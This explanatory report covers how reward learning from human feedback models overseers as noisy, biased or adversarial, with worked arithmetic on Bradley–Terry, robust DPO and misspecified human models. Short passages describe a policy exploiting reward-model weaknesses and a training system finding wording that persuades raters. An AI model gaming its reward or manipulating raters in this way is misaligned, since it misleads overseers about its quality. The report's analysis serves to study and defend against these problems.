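# Modeling overseers as noisy, biased or adversarial when learning from their feedback

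## What a learner must assume about the people who judge it

Many AI systems learn what to aim for from people's judgments. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a model to their choices. These judgments can be wrong because people misclick or favor confident prose, and occasionally someone may want the project to fail. Designers therefore must assume something about how the judgments go wrong. Published methods mostly assume random noise around the right answer, a systematic bias in some direction, or corruption that can affect any of the judgments, up to a fixed limit. The choice of assumption changes what a system learns from the same data, and it matters more as the system gets better at pursuing the goal it has learned.

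In this report, an overseer is the person, group or AI judge whose feedback trains a system, and a rater or annotator is an overseer who labels data. The true reward measures how good an outcome is by the standard the feedback should convey. The learned reward is the system's estimate of the true reward.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by acting and receiving scores. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as its position, its battery level and which rooms are dirty. An action is something it can do, like turning left or driving back to the dock. The reward is a number for how well it is doing, such as one point per square metre cleaned. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this rule.

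A Markov decision process (MDP) combines all this in one mathematical object. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists its parts: states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, the vacuum's chance of reaching the kitchen depends on where it is now, regardless of how it got there.

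A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best available policy. If the best policy would clean 40 square metres in an hour and the robot cleans 31, its regret is 9. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define worst-case regret as the largest regret a policy suffers in any environment it might face. Both measures use true reward, so a robot with a stuck dirt sensor can get a perfect score from that sensor and still have very large regret.

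For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat prompts as independent, so the long chain of states becomes a single choice per prompt.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that developers have already tuned on human-written examples, then proceeds in three steps.

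Raters first compare answers, which is much easier than writing ideal ones. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The question is whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change, and suggests checking a current source. The second answer is more up to date, more cautious and much longer, but the label records only that the rater preferred it, not why.

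Next, developers train a reward model. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. Because the probability depends only on that difference, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

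The last step is policy optimization. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, minus a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

expected learned reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

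RLHF remains in wide use. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the models whose training relies on it. A closely related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the rater with an automatic checker, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Checkers also make mistakes, and because researchers can plant errors in them, some of the cleanest evidence about faulty feedback comes from studies of this method.

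### Why feedback is uninformative without an overseer model

Suppose a learner starts with even odds on which of two answers is better, and a rater then picks answer A over answer B. The learner's conclusion depends on what it assumes about the rater. If it assumes the rater is right nine times in ten, the probability that A is better rises to 0.9. If it assumes the rater misread the instructions and marks the worse answer nine times in ten, the probability falls to 0.1. If it assumes the rater always clicks the left-hand button, the probability stays at 0.5.

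Bayes' rule states the general point:

P(true reward given feedback) ∝ P(feedback given true reward) × P(true reward)

The learner multiplies its prior belief about the true reward by P(feedback given true reward). This second factor is the overseer model, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each true reward the overseer might have in mind. If these probabilities were the same for every true reward, even a million labels would leave the learner's belief unchanged. A developer who simply fits a reward model to the labels is still using an overseer model, because the formula that turns score differences into choice probabilities is one.

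The same scheme covers more than comparisons. Jeon and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, with a probability that depends on the reward and on the options. Switching a robot off, for example, is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. They add that using the off switch has a different meaning when it is the only control than when the person could have corrected the robot instead. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this framework for demonstrations and emergency stops, with one parameter for how reliably the overseer picks the better option.

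A learner's model of its overseer is misspecified when it differs from how the overseer actually behaves. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that such misspecification can lead to wrong inferences about the reward.

### Noise, systematic bias and corruption

Let A and B be two answers to one prompt, with A truly better. A label in favor of B is an error.

Noise is random error in an overseer's labels. For any given pair of items, each label is independent of the others, and the overseer is more likely to pick the better item than the worse one.

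Systematic bias is error in the same direction whenever some feature is present. In the simplest model, the rater judges answers by r + b·f, where r is the true reward, f measures the feature (such as length), and b is the size of the bias. If b is small, the better answer still wins most comparisons, but the bias is present in all of them.

A corruption model assumes that at most εn of n labels are wrong, but assumes nothing about which labels those are or the direction of their errors. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses this model, with an attacker who arbitrarily changes a fraction ε of the dataset. In a related setting, the corrupt reward MDP, the agent sees a wrong reward in some states.

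Types of feedback error differ in what the error depends on. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in automatic checkers that answer only "right" or "wrong". An error is random noise if it depends on nothing about the question or the output except whether the output is correct. It is systematic if it depends on other features of them, as when a checker accepts anything containing a certain keyword. Comparisons need a small extension of this definition, because people confuse options of similar quality more often than obvious mismatches. An error rate that varies only with the gap in true reward is still noise. Corruption may depend on anything, including the other labels and the algorithm that will learn from them.

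This dependence matters in practice because a policy can learn to trigger errors that depend on its output, but not random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of those studies, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions scored 72.02 on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85 with clean rewards. When Egashira and colleagues had a checker accept any output containing the word "python", accuracy on an arithmetic task ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. Models tolerate random flips only up to a point (another model collapsed at 30%), and none of these checkers was a person, but the contrast is too large to be explained by details of the set-up.

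More labels can reduce random error but not systematic error, a distinction long used in metrology, the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, generally with an average of zero. It defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. If a rater is right 70% of the time, a single label is wrong three times in ten, but the majority of 101 independent labels is wrong less than once in a thousand. If the rater is biased, extra labels give a more precise estimate of r + b·f, but that estimate comes no closer to r.

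Collecting more labels does not eliminate the error caused by corruption either, if the corrupted share stays the same. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, shows why using a simple task, estimating the center of a bell curve from n data points. An adversary inspects the data and then replaces a share ε of it. The adversary can shift the average by any amount by altering just one point. The median is far more robust, with an error at most on the order of 1/√n + ε. No estimator improves on that order, so the ε term remains even as more data shrink the 1/√n term toward zero.

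The remaining test is what the learner must know to correct the error. Correcting noise requires very little knowledge. A learner that knows only that the error rate is below one half can tell which of two answers is better, given enough labels on the pair. If it also knows the exact rate, it can recover how strong the preference was. To correct bias, the learner must know which feature sways the judges and by how much, or have some labels free of the bias. The JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for a *known* systematic error.

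Pan and colleagues work with likes and dislikes of single answers, where the arithmetic is easy to follow. Let μ be the chance that a deserved like turns into a dislike, and ν the chance of the reverse. Then

P(observed like) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(deserved like) + ν

Suppose 70% of the observed ratings are likes. The true share could be 75%, with both error rates at 0.1, or 50%, with ν (the rate at which dislikes are recorded as likes) at 0.4 and μ (the reverse) at zero. When the error rates vary from answer to answer, noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Pan and colleagues add a small set of clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. They call all such error noise. This report calls it bias when some feature of the answer predicts the error's direction, and repeated annotation then helps only if the additional annotators don't share that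 bias.

To handle corrupted feedback, the learner only has to assume an upper limit on ε, the fraction of feedback that is corrupted. It doesn't need to know which feature the corruption involves, which direction it shifts the judgments, or who is responsible. With so weak an assumption, some error remains no matter how much data the learner collects.

### Four cases

A slip of the mouse is noise. It is unrelated to the content of the answers and averages out over repeated judgments. But if the hand tends to slip towards the left-hand button and the new model's answers always appear on the left, the slips consistently favor the new model. Shuffling the order removes this bias and leaves only noise.

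An overseer's preference for long answers is a systematic bias if the feedback isn't supposed to reward length. If the people the system serves want longer answers, that preference is part of the true reward and there is no error to correct. No number of labels can settle which is the case, because the question is what standard the labels should be judged by.

A learner needs the corruption model when a rater wants to sabotage training. If the rater reverses every label and the learner knows it, the learner can flip the labels back and lose no information. A more dangerous rater labels most pairs correctly and lies where it does the most damage, so no stable feature distinguishes the false labels. The learner may be able to assume only a limit on the share of labels that such a rater can corrupt.

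It is hard to decide whether to treat the errors of an honest rater fooled by persuasive answers as bias or as corruption, and the question is left open for now. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people favor assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. In a fixed set of answers, this preference looks like a bias toward a feature that could be identified and measured. But a system in training keeps writing new answers, and if it finds whatever wording persuades raters, their errors may fall where an adversary would have put them.

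### What overseers do, what the learner assumes, what a guarantee must cover

Discussions of faulty feedback often conflate three separate questions. One is how overseers err, a factual question whose answer varies with the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that disagreement among annotators is mostly random error when they understand the question the same way, hold settled views on it and use an interface that does not distort their answers. These conditions plausibly hold when annotators choose between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, but often do not when they judge harm or political neutrality.

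Developers choose which model of the overseer the learner uses, and that model can be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the model implicit in ordinary RLHF, which assumes that each person has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the signal. Developers can apply this model to every label in a dataset although it suits only some of them. They may do so knowingly, because the model is easy to fit and they expect the damage to be small.

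A guarantee also needs a standard, such as average regret or worst-case regret. Suppose the feedback might be wrong in a hundred equally likely ways. One policy has a regret of 1 in ninety-nine of these cases and 500 in the last, for an average of 5.99. Another has a regret of 10 in every case. The first policy is better on average, but the second is better in the worst case. The choice between these standards depends on how bad a regret of 500 would be and how far one trusts the claim that the hundred cases are equally likely, not on anything about the raters.

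A designer who believes every rater is honest may still want a guarantee against arbitrary errors in 5% of the labels, because nobody knows where the honest mistakes will fall. Kamath lists several reasons data may be contaminated, including mistakes in compiling the dataset, wrong modeling assumptions and deliberate poisoning, and the same mathematics covers them all. The "adversary" in these proofs is a way of taking the maximum over possible errors and doesn't imply that anyone is malicious. Similarly, an engineer may design a bridge to hold a solid line of loaded trucks without expecting one.

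## Noise: the Boltzmann-rational overseer

A model of a noisy overseer should make mistakes likelier when the options are close in value. The Boltzmann-rational model does this with a single constant. Faced with several options, the overseer picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r is the true reward, the sum runs over all the options c′, and β is zero or more. With two options, a and b, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

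P(a preferred to b) = σ(β·(r(a) − r(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats β as a coefficient for how rational the person is. If *a* is better than *b* by 1, an overseer with β = 0.1 picks *a* 52.5% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. As β approaches zero, every choice becomes a coin toss and the labels carry no information. As β grows without limit, the overseer always picks the better option, however small the difference.

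Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the product of β and the reward can be inferred from choices. Reward-model training usually leaves β out, so it becomes part of the learned reward's scale. That scale still matters in policy optimization, because doubling the learned reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty τ.

### Where the model came from

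Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option formula in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general version in 1959 from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options should not depend on which other options are available. An awkward consequence is that adding a near-copy of one of two equally good answers cuts the other's share of choices from a half to a third. Pairwise labels avoid this problem because the overseer only compares two answers at a time.

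Brian Ziebart and colleagues later justified the formula in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior. They derived it from the principle of maximum entropy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the Boltzmann distribution is the most random one that matches certain constraints taken from observed behavior. The formula has since become one of the field's three standard behavioral models. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) regard all three as too simple for real people.

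Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the two-option formula to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers compared the learned reward to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

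Researchers still use the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to a chooser who is still finding out what is good. Boltzmann noise alone does not describe learning, so the paper also assumes that the chooser's estimate of the reward converges to the truth over time.

### Why noise helps the learner

Take three answers to one prompt, with true rewards 3, 2 and 0, and an overseer with β = 1. Over many thousands of comparisons, the first answer beats the second 73% of the time, the second beats the third 88% of the time, and the first beats the third 95% of the time. A learner that knows β can run the sigmoid backwards. If p is the share of comparisons that a wins against b, then

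r(a) − r(b) = (1/β)·log(p/(1 − p))

This gives gaps of about 1, 2 and 3. We can infer from the mistakes how much better each answer is, but not the zero point, since choices depend only on differences.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved in general that, if β is known, unlimited comparisons between all possible courses of action determine each one's return (its total discounted reward) up to a single added constant. Lang and colleagues point out that this constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the comparisons fully determine the optimal policy. The reward of each step can remain ambiguous, because moving reward from one step to another may leave the totals unchanged. With a language model, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the unknown constant can differ from prompt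 to prompt, but this doesn't affect which answers the policy should favor.

A noisy overseer's labels can settle some choices between policies that error-free labels can't. If an overseer never errs, the labels might show only that the first of three answers always beats the second, and the second always beats the third. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these labels, and so do rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The system may then have to choose between a policy that always gives the second answer and one that gives the first answer half the time and the third half the time. The mixed policy earns 1.5 on average under either set of rewards. Always giving the second answer earns 2 under the first set, which is better, but only 1 under the second set, which is worse.

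The same difficulty arises when a model has to trade performance on some prompts against performance on others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only the order of answers can always select the most preferred of the models it could train. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a lower bound on the loss. It assumes that a language model learns m strategies in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which strategy to use for which question. There are far too many questions for the model to match each one with its ideal strategy. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for any training algorithm there is some true reward on which its result falls short of the best achievable by a factor of at least the order of √m.

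Counting wins penalizes strategies that lose often by a little and win rarely by a lot. Suppose a direct style of answering beats a careful one by 0.1 on nine prompts and loses by 5 on the tenth. The direct style wins nine to one, although the careful style is better by 4.1 in total. Zhao and colleagues suspect that something similar happens to backtracking, where a model stops to correct its own reasoning. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, generated two correct answers to each, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

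### How much of this survives in practice

The benefit of noise depends on the shape of the curve linking value to choice. In the older Thurstone or probit model, the overseer compares the two values after adding a bell-curve error to each, which gives a slightly different S-shape from the sigmoid. Suppose one answer wins 73% of its comparisons and another wins 99.9%. The value gap implied by the second win rate is 6.9 times the first under the sigmoid, but 5.0 times under the probit curve. Both curves rank every pair the same way, so choosing the wrong one distorts the trade-offs between answers without changing their order.

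Other curves destroy the information altogether. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of Bradley–Terry in which a wins with probability u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)), where u is a positive measure of value. A share of 75% then means that a is worth three times as much as b. The values could be 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.03 and 0.01, so the learner cannot tell a prompt where the choice matters from one where it hardly does. They prove that under this noise the shortfall can grow in proportion to m. They also doubt that anyone can verify the noise model in most applications, or that noise tracks strength of preference when annotators judge reasoning. They suggest also asking for some numerical ratings. The number needed grows only with the square of log m, and the ratings reduce the shortfall to a constant factor.

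Even if the sigmoid is exactly right, large reward gaps are hard to estimate from finite data. At β = 1, a gap of 5 gives a win rate of 99.3% and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%. A hundred labels on the pair would be unanimous about half the time with a gap of 5 and about 90% of the time with a gap of 7, so they barely distinguish the two. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the reward model has to estimate win rates by pooling pairs it treats as similar, and the accuracy of those estimates depends as much on the pooling as on the raters.

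### Labels that flip at a fixed rate

Boltzmann errors vanish as the gap grows. Misclicks and lapses of attention do not. The simplest way to add them is to suppose that the overseer first makes a Boltzmann choice, favoring a with probability p, and that the recorded label then flips with probability e, whatever the pair. This is the earlier formula for likes and dislikes with both error rates equal to e, so the observed share of labels favoring a is

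q = e + (1 − 2e)·p

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, the observed share is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. A learner that knows e can invert the formula, p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e), and recover 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows what happens to the order:

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)·(p − ½)

When e is below ½, q and p are on the same side of ½, so the better answer still wins most of its comparisons. At e = ½ every pair looks like a tie, and above ½ the order reverses.

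A learner that ignores the flips gets the order right but underestimates the gaps. For p = 0.8, the true gap is log 4, or 1.39, but the learner infers 1.05 from the observed 0.74. For p = 0.999, the true gap is 6.9, but the learner infers 2.2, close to the largest gap it could infer from any pair. Almost all of this compression occurs in lopsided comparisons, which should have decided the outcome in the example of the direct and careful styles.

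Christiano and colleagues built a correction of this kind into their reward model in 2017. They assumed, rather than measured, a 10% chance that the person responds uniformly at random. This is the same as a flip rate of 5%, because half of the random responses happen to be right. They reasoned that human raters have a constant probability of error, however large the difference in reward. The correction also limits how much any single label can add to the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). Under the plain formula, a misclick on a pair with a reward difference of 7 adds about 7 to the loss. With the correction, it adds at most log 20, or about 3.

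### Direct preference optimization

Much of the recent work on flipped labels concerns a method that skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual RLHF objective, including its KL penalty τ. The policy π that maximizes it has a known form. For each answer y to a given prompt,

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z is hopeless in practice, because it involves every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives

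r(y) = τ·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ·log Z

and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rationality constant set to 1, leaves an expression that contains only the policy:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(h), where h = τ·log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − τ·log(π(b)/π₀(b))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model to minimize −log σ(h) over the labeled pairs, where a is the chosen answer. The papers on DPO use β for the KL weight, which is written τ here and is unrelated to the overseer's rationality.

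The method models the overseer implicitly, because its loss assumes Bradley–Terry. The strength of a preference directly sets how far the policy moves. If 80% of raters prefer a, the odds are four to one, and with τ = 0.1 an exact fit requires the policy to multiply the relative probability of the two answers by 4^10, or about a million. If flipped labels reduce the observed share to 74%, the factor falls to about 35,000.

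### A loss that cancels the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss that, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Let L(a) = −log σ(h) be the ordinary loss when the label favors a, and L(b) = −log σ(−h) the loss when it favors b. The corrected losses C(a) and C(b) must satisfy

(1 − e)·C(a) + e·C(b) = L(a)
(1 − e)·C(b) + e·C(a) = L(b)

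The first line covers a clean label for a, which stays as it is with probability 1 − e and flips with probability e. The second line does the same for b. Multiplying the first line by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, gives

C(a) = ((1 − e)·L(a) − e·L(b)) / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.1 this is 1.125·L(a) − 0.125·L(b). The learner gives each label slightly more weight than usual and subtracts a small term to account for the chance that the label is backwards.

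An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO, uses (1 − e)·L(a) + e·L(b), with a plus sign and no division. In the running example, the clean share is 0.8 and the observed share is 0.74. Minimizing the ordinary loss gives σ(h) = 0.74, and minimizing the corrected loss gives 0.8. The conservative loss gives 0.69, which is further from the clean share than the ordinary result, because it applies the flips again to labels that are already noisy.

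The direct approach is to put the flip probability e into the likelihood and minimize −log((1 − e)·σ(h) + e·σ(−h)), as in the 2017 correction by Christiano and colleagues. With enough data, this loss has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss, where σ(h) = 0.8, although Chowdhury and colleagues also criticize it because, as they correctly say, its average over flips differs from the clean loss.

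The price of noise appears in the denominator. For a simple class of policies with d parameters trained on n labels, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order of

(1/(1 − 2e))·√(d/n)

The number of labels needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. Compared with noiseless labels, that is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 25 times at 40%, and 2,500 times at 49%. The proof assumes that the flip rate is known, though in practice the researchers tune it by cross-validation. It also assumes coverage, meaning that the starting model's answers vary in every direction that matters to the reward, because correcting the labels can't provide information about answers nobody compared.

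In their main test, a small language model, GPT-2 Large, continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the corrected loss reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Applying the same correction to a separate reward model raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The flips were uniform by design, so these results show how well the method works when its assumption holds exactly.

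The corrected loss also has a weakness that doesn't show up in the average. If a pair has only one label, C(a) has no minimum. As h grows, L(a) falls toward zero while L(b) keeps rising, so the loss goes to minus infinity. In ordinary DPO, the push from a label fades once the model fits it. The correction adds a constant e/(1 − 2e) to that push, which doesn't fade. At a flip rate of 40%, the constant is 2, twice the largest push in ordinary DPO. The theory avoids the problem by bounding the parameters, but a large network can fit single labels, including the flipped ones.

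Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that strong assumptions about noise, such as a known flip rate, may be unrealistic. They let the true share lie anywhere within √(ρ·q(1 − q)) of the observed share q, where the designer chooses ρ, and train against the worst value in that band. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the band has no width and the method becomes ordinary DPO. It differs from DPO only when q comes from repeated votes or an AI judge's probabilities.

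### Error rates that depend on the item

An overseer is unlikely to mislabel every pair at the same rate. The smallest change to that assumption is to let the rate depend on how close the two options are. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), whose method asks which of two preferences is stronger, simulates such errors by flipping labels more often when the strengths are similar, and describes this as more realistic than uniform flipping. As long as a larger gap between two answers always means a higher win rate for the better one, the learner can still recover the order of the answers, but it can recover the sizes of the gaps only if it knows how win rate depends on gap size.

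Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair x its own flip rate, e(x). Their loss is the likelihood form with e(x) in place of e. They estimate e(x) with a small logistic model whose inputs are the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how strongly the policy already prefers one answer. A label has no influence on training when e(x) = 0.5, and above 0.5 the policy learns the opposite of what the label records.

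They prove that, with unlimited data, minimizing this loss gives the same result as training on clean labels, provided that no e(x) equals 0.5 and the estimates of e(x) are accurate. The second condition is harder to meet because, as with the likes and dislikes, observed shares alone cannot separate preferences from error rates that vary from item to item. Xu and colleagues also prove that their estimate of the flip rates converges quickly, but that proof assumes the policy's preference probabilities are already correct, so each proof relies on the other half of the method being right.

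With 40% of the labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, a small model trained with this combination ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly. Ordinary DPO ranked 51.9% correctly, and the fixed-rate correction of Chowdhury and colleagues 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. But the flips were systematic bias by the definitions used here. The researchers computed a flip probability from features of each pair and flipped the label whenever that probability exceeded 0.8, so the same pair would be mislabeled every time. The method succeeded because the learner's flip model used answer length, one of the features that determined the flips.

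When the item-dependent error rate e(x) exceeds one half, the overseer is more likely to choose the worse answer, so the error is clearly no longer just noise. Below one half, symmetric flips preserve the order within each pair but still distort comparisons between pairs. For example, a preference of 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.3 is observed as 0.66, while a weaker preference of 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.05 is observed as 0.77. If the flip rate rises with length, the learner will consistently understate differences between long answers.

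Flips that favor one side can reverse the order at a much lower error rate. Xu and colleagues use only features that stay the same when the two answers swap places, such as the absolute difference in length, so their flips cannot favor long answers as such. Suppose instead that the shorter of two answers would win 60% of the time under clean labels, and that the rater mislabels 30% of those pairs in favor of the longer answer but never errs the other way. Only 18% of all labels are wrong, yet the longer answer now wins 58% of the time. A learner that corrects for an 18% error rate as if the flips were symmetric will change the 58% to 62.5%, which is even further from the true figure of 40%.

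## Systematic bias and the cost of a wrong overseer model

A wrong overseer model can also mislead a system that learns from people's actions instead of their labels, and researchers have studied the resulting errors most closely in this setting. People's actions depend on both their goals and how they plan, so a system with a wrong model of their planning will infer the wrong goals.

### Biases as changes to planning

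A perfect planner values each state by considering every action, looking one step ahead, and adding the value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′))

In this Bellman equation, V(s) is the value of state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and γ is the discount factor. A planner can solve it by setting V to zero everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round extends the plan by one step.

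In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) express a range of biases, each as a change to one part of this equation. A short-sighted person has a γ that is too low, or stops after h rounds and ignores anything more than h steps away. A person with wrong beliefs about how the world works uses the wrong P. For example, people often overestimate their control over chance events, which Chan and colleagues model by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling. With n = 3, an 80% chance of success looks like 98%. An over-optimistic person inflates the probability of good outcomes by a factor of exp(ω × value). With ω = 1, a coin toss between outcomes worth 2 and 0 looks like an 88% chance of the better one.

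### A short-sighted person mistaken for a noisy one

One test environment is a 5×5 grid of ice with some holes and two reward squares, one at the top and one at the bottom. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and falling into a hole gives a reward of −10. In one example, a simulated person walks to the bottom reward. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. But the simulated person plans at most four steps ahead and goes to the bottom because the top reward is beyond that horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore gets the reward wrong.

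Suppose a short-sighted person repeatedly chooses between a near reward worth 1 and a far reward that the learner initially thinks is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0. The person takes the near reward in both cases, so the choice carries no information about the far one. But a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 assigns a 12% probability to the person taking the near reward if the far one is worth 3, and 73% if it is worth 0. Each choice therefore multiplies the learner's odds in favor of 0 by about six, and after five choices those odds exceed 8,000 to 1. If the far reward is really worth 3, the learner would have done better to keep its original even odds.

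Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They simulated people because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person, or check a real person's reward independently of the behavior being explained. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. In each problem, a simulated planner with one bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner then applied Bayes' rule exactly. The score was the negative log probability the learner gave to the true reward.

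When the learner wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational person, inference could be worse than keeping the prior. This damage was also much larger than the differences between biases that the learner modeled correctly. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This was true even when the learner confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and a cut-off horizon.

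### A known bias can make inference easier

The other finding, which surprised the researchers, was that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. When the learner had enough data and knew the bias exactly, this happened at some setting of every type of bias they tried except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

In a driving simulation, a driver who plans less far ahead reveals more about their reward. The driver has to merge into traffic and has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much weight they give to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner gains only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who plans three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if speed matters enough and merges normally otherwise, so the learner gains 0.70 nats, about half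 the maximum.

As with Boltzmann noise, the errors carry information about the reward. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. However, the learner benefits only if it has a precise model of the bias. These simulated people also had only one bias each, while real people have a mixture.

### How a tiny modeling error can ruin the inference

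No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result that supports this and one that goes against it. Their learner observes a set of actions and picks the reward parameters θ that make them most likely under its assumed model. They measure the error in the model by the KL divergence between the person's true behavior and the assumed behavior, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

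Their negative result, Theorem 2, covers any problem with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any dataset and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behavior differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every reward, and whose single most likely action in each observed state is the one in the dataset. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible.

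The proof uses the dataset to define this person's behavior. The person behaves exactly as the model assumes, except when the reward has one particular value, far from the learner's estimate. In that case, the probability density over their actions has a spike at each action in the dataset. The spikes are tall enough to make those actions the most likely, but so narrow that they contain almost no probability in total, which keeps the KL divergence small. The learner's model doesn't include the spikes, so the learner attributes the actions to a different reward.

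The stated constant is slightly too strong. If possible rewards range from 0 to 1 and the learner estimates 0.5, the true reward is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. The construction does guarantee an error of a quarter, which is still large.

Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions while nearly identical actions remain improbable. The spikes are also so narrow that this person would almost never take an action inside one, so a dataset made up entirely of such actions would be extremely unlikely. The theorem shows what an adversary could do by choosing the data and the bias together, but it gives little reason to worry about an honest person's biases.

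### When small errors stay small

Theorem 3 is the positive result. It assumes that the true and assumed behavior are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c above zero. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL(true behavior ‖ assumed behavior)

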